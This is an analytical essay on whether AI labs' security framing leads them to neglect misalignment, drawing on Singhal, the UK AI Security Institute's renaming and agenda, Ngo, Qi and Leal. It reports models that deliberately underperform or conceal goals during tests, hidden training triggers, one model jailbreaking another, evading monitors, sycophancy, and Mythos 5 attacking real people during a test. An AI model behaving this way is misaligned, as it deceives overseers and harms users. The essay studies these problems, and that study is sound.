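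Whether misalignment gets too little attention depends on how much it deserves. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, called alignment "one of the most urgent and under-resourced challenges of our time" in a July 2025 UK government press release. But he was launching a fund for alignment research, and he meant the whole field, including the parts that involve an adversary.

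### Singhal's case that labs deliver security

Singhal, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, asks what the labs' frameworks would have to show before they deserved the name "safety". The standard definitions of safety and security, Singhal argues, differ in three ways:

| | Safety | Security |
|---|---|---|
| Reference (the standard for judging the result) | The risk that society will tolerate | A policy that the system's owner writes |
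| Scope | The whole system, including its users and their foreseeable misuse | The boundaries in the policy, often around one component |
| End state | The remaining risk is tolerable, though people reassess it as conditions change | None against an adversary who adapts, so the owner decides what is enough |

A gun in a locked safe is secure, because only its owner can use it. A society is safe from guns when people don't shoot each other, and that depends on laws, training and norms as well as locks.

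By this comparison, frontier safety frameworks are security documents. The developer sets the thresholds and judges whether its own safeguards are good enough. Meta, for instance, promises to proceed only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", which Meta itself defines. The frameworks also focus on whether the model stays within the developer's limits, although harm depends just as much on who deploys the model, which tools it can use and what people do with its answers. Better limits wouldn't solve this, because no rules written in advance can cover every situation. Singhal adds, citing the sociologist Charles Perrow, that each new safeguard makes a system more complex and can create new ways for accidents to happen.

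Singhal expects developers to reply that their frameworks already consider how people will use a model and who in the company is responsible, so the model's abilities are a reasonable place to start. Singhal accepts this and agrees that safeguards on the model are necessary. The problem comes at the end, when the developer that chose the risks and set the thresholds also approves its own safeguards.

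Singhal objects just as strongly to saying that a model has "gone rogue", and is not calling for more work on misalignment. In Singhal's view, a model's judgment comes from the people who produced its training data, ranked its answers and wrote its principles. Singhal compares the model to a speed bump, an example from the sociologist Bruno Latour, which keeps slowing traffic as an engineer intended after the engineer has left. On this view, a rogue model has crossed a limit that people set, in a situation they didn't foresee. A company that blames the model will retrain it or tighten a threshold, and the record will leave out the people whose decisions led to the failure.

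Singhal finds the same gap in California's SB 53. The law counts some cases in which a model deceives its developer as critical safety incidents, but its definition doesn't cover the role of whoever prompted or configured the model, unless they were testing it for deception. Singhal wants incident reports to record who decided what, and wants the written principles that labs give their models to bind the labs too. Singhal would also require a developer that kept its methods secret to show that its model had not caused a reported harm.

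OpenAI's account of the flattering update traced the failure to choices that staff had made, which shows why it is useful to ask who decided. But a record of decisions wouldn't explain why Betley's model endorsed enslaving people, because the insecure code it was trained on contained no such opinions. Singhal admits that training sometimes produces behavior that none of the contributors expected, so labs still have to study the models themselves. Singhal also says that the argument is about what to call these measures and leaves open how well they work, so it can't show that labs neglect anything.

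### How Britain's AI Safety Institute changed its name

Britain offers a rough test of whether a security label narrows an organization's work, because its government renamed an existing AI safety body. On February 14, 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute, which dated from November 2023, would become the AI Security Institute. In a letter to a parliamentary committee ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected the institute's work on weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which he said his department was addressing in other ways. It would also have a new criminal misuse team, working with the Home Office.

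Critics raised different concerns. *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025) reported that the institute was dropping societal risks and no longer appeared to be focusing on the danger of AI "running amok". Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, told Meyer that a whole range of harms might go unaddressed. The research group AI Now, in its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025), objected to what it saw as the government's turn toward military and national security uses of AI.

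The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, came closest to the four-step charge in *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025). It complained that the new remit covered only harms with "a clear perpetrator", and compared this to worrying only about who the pilot is and ignoring whether the airplane is safe. The group also noted that Chinese has one word, *ānquán*, for both safety and security.

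Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. In his letter, he also warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious people.

The AI Security Institute's later work supports Kyle on misalignment. In May 2025 it published *Our Research Agenda*. A companion post, *UK AISI's Alignment Team*, describes a team working on AI systems that pursue a harmful course outside human control. The agenda says this team will begin with honesty, because a deceptive system could hide its other faults. A separate control team looks for ways to limit the damage if alignment fails. The institute also adapted fault trees and STPA, two methods from safety engineering, to map the risks from autonomous systems.

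The agenda is also the closest thing to a public record of how effort is divided. Three of its six risk areas are kinds of misuse: cyberattacks, dangerous science and crime. A fourth, autonomous systems, includes both misuse that escalates out of control and systems that act harmfully without real oversight. The other two are society's resilience to AI and AI's influence on people. Among the teams working on solutions, one tests safeguards against attackers, while the control and alignment teams work on misalignment. The agenda lists only headings, not the staff or money behind each.

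By February 2026, the AI Security Institute's Alignment Project had £27 million available, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and had made its first grants to 60 projects in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The institute puts its own funding at £66 million a year. In October 2026, the institute published an investigation of Mythos 5's attack on real people during one of its tests, in the same week as two studies of the misuse of biological AI models.

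The fears about bias were justified, since the government itself had announced that change. But the institute gave other social harms more attention than the critics expected. It published a large study in *Science* of how chatbots persuade people, and its agenda proposed studying whether people who ask AI for advice on health, relationships or careers end up better or worse off. The proposed research could detect cases like that of the patient who stopped taking heart medicine.

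The institute therefore shows that an organization can study misalignment seriously despite having a security name and an interim director from the intelligence agency GCHQ. But unlike a lab, it has no product to launch, and Irving had worked on alignment at OpenAI years before the renaming. The label might do more harm in an organization without anyone with his background.

### Whether to keep the categories apart

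Qi and colleagues would keep both traditions and judge every safeguard both with and without an adversary. Suppose a filter stops 95% of the bad answers that honest users would otherwise see, but a determined attacker gets past it within ten tries. It would look useless if tested only with attacks and excellent if tested only with ordinary questions. Qi and colleagues complain that people have dismissed alignment training on the evidence of attacks alone, although it clearly reduces accidental harm.

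Qi and colleagues also worry about misunderstandings between fields. Academics might campaign for "AI safety" rules that they assume cover security, while policymakers who separate the two leave security out. Britain's critics feared the reverse, that a body named for security would leave out safety. The proposal to test for both addresses that criticism, but it includes no guidance on how a lab should divide limited staff between the two.

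Richard Ngo would drop the distinction between misuse and misalignment. In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a short talk based on his research at OpenAI and offered as a provocation, he argues that the distinction made sense when AI was a tool, but that someone who misuses an AI agent will simply tell it to do something harmful. After that, the agent's behavior may look just like that of an agent that chose the same goal itself.

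Ngo thinks the technical work overlaps too. A lab that monitors users for misuse has built much of what it needs to monitor models. A model that behaves well until a signal makes it misbehave is hard to detect for the same reasons whether a saboteur planted the signal or the model chose it. When one model passes another a hidden message that makes it misbehave, the first has in effect jailbroken the second. Filters that Anthropic had built to stop human hackers would have blocked its own models' break-ins, which supports Ngo's view.

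Ngo argues that, for policy, the type of actor matters more than whether a human or an AI is in charge. People who fear that terrorists will use AI to make biological weapons usually want to restrict open models. But states have built most of the worst biological weapons, and they will have powerful AI regardless. Someone worried mainly about states might want more open models, to help defenders. Ngo therefore proposes a single category, the "misaligned coalition", for any group of humans and AIs that tries to seize power illegitimately.

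Ngo's category works well for sabotage, theft and coups, but adopting it would make other kinds of misalignment even easier to miss. A chatbot that flatters a patient isn't trying to gain power and has no coalition behind it, so the category excludes it. A lab that replaced "misalignment" with Ngo's term would lose the one heading under which somebody might have looked for flattery.

Leal takes a more practical view that testers should keep using security methods and judge them by the harm they prevent. In one benchmark, Leal's team set up 24 leading models as company chatbots with identical guardrails. Attackers could exploit every one, with success rates from a few percent to well over 60%. Leal considers these rates less important than the fraud, leaked data or dangerous advice that successful attacks would cause.

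A small example with invented numbers shows how much this changes. Say that 50 people a month try an attack that works 60% of the time, while 20,000 honest patients ask a question that draws a flattering and dangerous answer 1% of the time:

$$50 \times 0.60 = 30 \text{ harmful answers} \qquad 20{,}000 \times 0.01 = 200 \text{ harmful answers}$$

A team that ranked problems by success rate would fix the attack first, while a team that ranked them by total harm would start with the flattery if the harms are equally bad. But the second team would need the 1% figure, which automated attacks won't produce. Leal's rule gives a lab a reason to look for problems that don't involve attackers, but the lab still needs another method to find them.

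### Neglected, or just hard to measure

A simpler explanation for any neglect of misalignment is that labs work on what they can measure, and AI's hacking ability can be measured clearly. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the AI Security Institute found the length of cyber tasks AI could complete on its own was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 in under five months. Doubling every eight months means growing about 2.8 times a year, and doubling every five months means growing about 5.3 times. Even prime minister Andy Burnham's warning in November that humans might lose control of AI drew on this research into hacking.

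Researchers have tried to measure loss of control more directly. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) gives each model a score that combines bad motives, the ability to do harm and skill at evading monitors. The models scored between 0.06 and 0.17, which is too low to enable a loss of control, according to the paper. Qwen3-14B and MiniMax-M2.5 had similar scores for very different reasons. Such a score is harder to interpret than the length of a task, and harder to use in deciding whether to release a model.

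Models that recognize tests make the difficulty worse. The institute's agenda describes several ways a model could hide a problem. It might misbehave too rarely for a small sample to catch, wait until a date when testing is probably over, or notice a test and deliberately do badly. In *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, a researcher who has spent almost five years at OpenAI warns that developers are losing the ability to learn how models behave when they think nobody is watching.

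Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, faced this problem when investigating the attack during the institute's own test. In simulated reruns, Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for believing its targets were not real. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers count bad behavior as important evidence of misalignment even when the model reasons that the setting is simulated.

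Security culture and difficulty of measurement predict the same thing in some cases and different things in others:

| Failure | Has an attacker? | Easy to test? | If security culture is the cause | If difficulty is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon instructions after a jailbreak | Yes | Yes | Attention | Attention |
| A hidden trigger planted in training data | Yes | No | Attention | Neglect |
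| Flattery of honest users | No | Yes | Neglect | Attention |
| A bad goal that a model conceals during tests | No | No | Neglect | Neglect |

Labs might neglect a form of misalignment because a security framing hides it, or because it is hard to measure. Concealed goals, the most debated example, can't separate these explanations, because both predict neglect. Sycophancy is much more informative, because Ethan Perez and colleagues published automated tests for it in December 2022. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process only in May 2025, after the failed update. By contrast, it had people attack GPT-4 with hostile prompts before releasing the model in March 2023. The delay of more than two years in adopting sycophancy tests is hard to explain by difficulty of measurement, and it fits the claim that a security framing hides misalignment.

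It also fits a commercial explanation, since many users enjoy flattery but almost no one likes being given false information. Invented facts don't involve an attacker either, yet OpenAI was already reporting tests of factual accuracy with GPT-4. If a security culture made labs overlook every failure without an adversary, OpenAI should have overlooked this one too.

The labs could settle much of this by publishing, for each kind of failure, the date a usable test first existed and the date a bad result on it could first stop a launch. If security culture is the cause, the gap between those dates will be longer for failures without an attacker, even among failures that users dislike. If the cause is instead that failures without an attacker are harder to test for, their tests will have arrived later but the gaps will be about the same.
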